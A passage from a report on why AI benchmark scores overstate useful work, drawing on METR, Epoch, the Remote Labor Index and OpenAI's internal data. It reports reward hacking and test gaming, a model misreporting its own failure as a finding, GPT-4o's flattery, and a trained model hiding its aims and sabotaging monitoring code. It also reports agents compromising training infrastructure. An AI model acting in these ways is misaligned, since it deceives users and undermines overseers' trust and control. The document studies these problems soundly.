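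Real tasks often mix these problems. To find out whether a new AI evaluation is useful, somebody has to build it and run it on several models, which is slow and expensive. METR's researchers judged the designs instead, and their judgments may be partly subjective. If models get much better at designing evaluations but not at handling philosophical arguments, a single line for "hard-to-check tasks" will hide the difference. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe could close for tasks that are expensive to check without closing for tasks where people dispute what counts as a good answer.

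### Why observation cannot settle the cause

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work, because companies have targeted these two areas and answers in both are easy to check. Either the targeting or the ease of checking could explain the acceleration, and the data can't distinguish between them.

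Epoch found no acceleration on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems and a program scores the results. Models attempt these problems without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This suggests that the pace of progress depends partly on what companies choose to train on, not only on whether a task can be checked. The evidence is thin, because Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in the trend.

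Adjusting for spending would not solve the problem, for much the same reason that adjusting for training data would not. Companies may spend more on coding partly because it is measurable, so managers can see the scores rise, and partly for the unrelated reason that it earns money. Separating the two would require knowing why each company spent what it did.

If clear rewards make each hour of training more productive, spending the same money on writing would produce smaller gains than in domains with clear rewards. If clear rewards mainly attract money, writing could improve just as fast with the same funding.

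Unmeasured progress is a separate problem, which researchers can partly correct. Sherburn ran TasteVal on 20 models released since 2023, including some released long before the test existed, whose developers could not have trained for it. The results show improvement that went unrecorded at the time. Researchers could do the same for other neglected skills if the old models remain available. But Sherburn first had to turn research taste into a score. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and testing older models does not remove that difficulty.

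A better natural experiment would be a domain that became easy to practice while its funding and training data stayed the same. Replicas of popular websites come close because they make tasks easier to repeat without changing the tasks or the tests of success. But a company that pays for thousands of replicas has already decided to invest in computer use, so its spending on it would rise at the same time.

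## Reports from deployed systems: high scores and useful work

People who deploy a model soon find out how well its scores predicted the value of its work. Programmers can measure the difference between score and value directly by running the same code through an automatic test suite and then submitting it to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it.

### Code that passes its tests

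METR first compared test results with human code review in 2025, on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its own staff reviewed the code. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of its passing code was ready to be added to the project without changes.

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

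Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 points below the automatic score.

Code can pass its tests and still be bad, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program that loads tables of data crashes when the file is empty. The tests for the repair check that an empty file now gives an empty table and that an ordinary file still loads. A model changes the loading function to return an empty table whenever anything goes wrong, and both tests pass. But someone who mistypes a file name now gets an empty table instead of an error message, and may not notice until their analysis gives strange results. A maintainer would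 reject this repair and ask for a short check for an empty file. Both repairs get a reward of 1 if the reward is based on the tests, so GRPO does not favor the better one.

The project could add a test for mistyped names, but some objections are hard to turn into tests. METR's maintainers rejected some repairs for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and others for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Code quality was still the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the tests do not measure it.

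Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a reviewer objects.

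OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a real change may also be too strict, because somebody wrote them to confirm that particular change. This probably had little effect on METR's result, because maintainers who looked at repairs that had failed the tests found valid ones on only 1 of 27 tasks.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Most office work has no test suite. Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items.

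That does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models may have met the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader could give credit for running the experiment, analyzing the data and stating a conclusion, even though the conclusion was wrong.

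A second study, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. So two models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in how much of their work somebody has to redo. But hand grading is slow, and with only a few tasks, one or two unusual results could account for part of the 17-point gap.

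The failures mostly involved poor judgment. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is another weakness of models used as judges. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why there were no passes on any of them. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

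An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress, as METR's count of useful evaluation designs could. But most of the practical benefit comes near the end of that progress, when people can stop checking and correcting every result.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The index measures the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

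The best result was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The best agent still failed on about five projects out of six, but the top success rate had risen more than sixfold in nine months.

This complicates the idea that models improve quickly only on tasks that a program grades, because people judged these projects and some of them require taste. But the projects also include web applications and data analysis, where practice on checkable tasks should help.

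### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also watch what happens when their own employees hand work to a model. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often its coding agents complete it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures from the company's November report:

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
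|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Readers can use these figures to check Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with work inside the companies. The estimated benchmark horizon, at an 80% success rate, is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

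METR's logistic curve gives a rough check on Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI. If the typical tasks in OpenAI's two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve through the October figures reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes and 50% at about 2.2 hours. The estimate is therefore plausible, although 16 minutes is a long extrapolation from tasks that take hours.

The multiple of 133 is less reliable because it depends on a forecast for the best models as of September 1. When Naam matches the benchmark estimate to the models that the companies' data describe, the multiple falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These multiples still rely on benchmark estimates extrapolated from Epoch's index. The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate, where the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported is about 12 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures suggest.

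Reliability seems to have improved more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon by about 30%. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would imply growth of about 3.8-fold over that period. With two points on each curve, the exact numbers mean little, but they fit Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted.

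Employees' tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in ways that make the comparison unfair to the models. People have attempted METR's tasks under test conditions, whereas an employee may ask for something impossible or leave out information that a colleague would know. One objection Naam considers is that some of the tasks were impossible. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap in OpenAI's results.

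Employees also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year. If the tasks within each band got harder in ways the time estimate misses, the models improved more than the success rates suggest.

For the September report, OpenAI used a classifier, itself an AI agent, to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This may overstate the models' success rate, because the easiest tasks to classify are probably also the easiest to check. People also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band.

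The November estimates of success were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Verifier's law would not suggest this gap, because a program can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes writing this code as complex, and difficulty probably explains the gap better than checkability does.

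Some of OpenAI's evidence of useful work doesn't depend on a grader. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Researchers were apparently getting help from agents instead of colleagues. But high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

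### Rewarding what users like

A chatbot company can collect a large amount of automatic feedback by letting users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The clicks are fast, cheap and available in parallel, so they meet several of Wei's criteria for a clear reward. But they can correlate badly with quality, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

On April 25 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

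A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest response 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest response scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66, but if they make up half, the flattering response does, 0.75 to 0.70. The ranking changes at about 43%, so a developer could keep increasing the weight on clicks without changing which response scores higher, and then see the model's behavior reverse.

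OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. But a trial that measures whether users like a model has much the same flaw as a reward based on their clicks. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favorable. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time.

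The episode is good evidence that a worse product can still get a high approval score. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward in particular. The diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, which changed several things in the same update and did not release versions that differed only in that reward.

### Cheating learned in training

Reward hacking can also affect behavior unrelated to the task. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments they knew a model could exploit. The environments came from the company's real training runs.

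The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct that it had not been trained to commit. It hid its aims and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

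According to the researchers, the model already associated cheating with other bad behavior, so strengthening the cheating also strengthened the rest. Something similar happened on a small scale in the arithmetic experiments, where rewarding the word "python" also taught a model to make up the output of code it had not run.

This suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the researchers told the model that exploiting the environment was acceptable. It cheated just as often, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because cheating with permission no longer resembled wrongdoing. The remedy does not fix the reward, so a model that earns full marks by cheating still gets no signal for writing better programs.

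The researchers supplied the documents and chose exploitable environments, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens in released models. Released models also cheat on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI monitor found many cases when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. Fable 5's reruns in InnovationEval are a more recent example.

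Such findings are hard to turn into a rate of cheating, even with access to every attempt. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If 2% of attempts involve cheating, it will flag about 2.2% of all attempts. If only 0.2% do, it will still flag about 1.1%. A tenfold difference in cheating would therefore produce only a twofold difference in the share of attempts flagged. The rate also depends on the task, since a model can exploit a weak test only if the task has one.

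Securing the environments that compute automatic rewards takes time away from training, because a company can't train at full speed in environments it doesn't trust. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, but paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI does not say whether the agents were trying to raise their rewards.

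### What companies choose to publish

The gap between scores and useful work appears in both independent studies and a developer's own records, so it is unlikely to come from one faulty method. The results can't be combined into one estimate of the gap's size, because none comes from a random sample of the work people give to AI and each measures usefulness differently. METR's maintainers worked on three software projects, Epoch used its own staff's tasks, and OpenAI reported on its own researchers.

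Companies also decide which internal data outsiders see. OpenAI published success rates that make its agents look much less capable than benchmarks do, and Naam credits Google with starting to do the same. Anthropic has released less such data. The gap between benchmark scores and useful work would look too small if a company published only its best results, but a company that wants to calm fears about automation might prefer figures that make the gap look large.

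Giving independent evaluators access does not fully solve this. METR had access to confidential information when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot examine it to decide between them.
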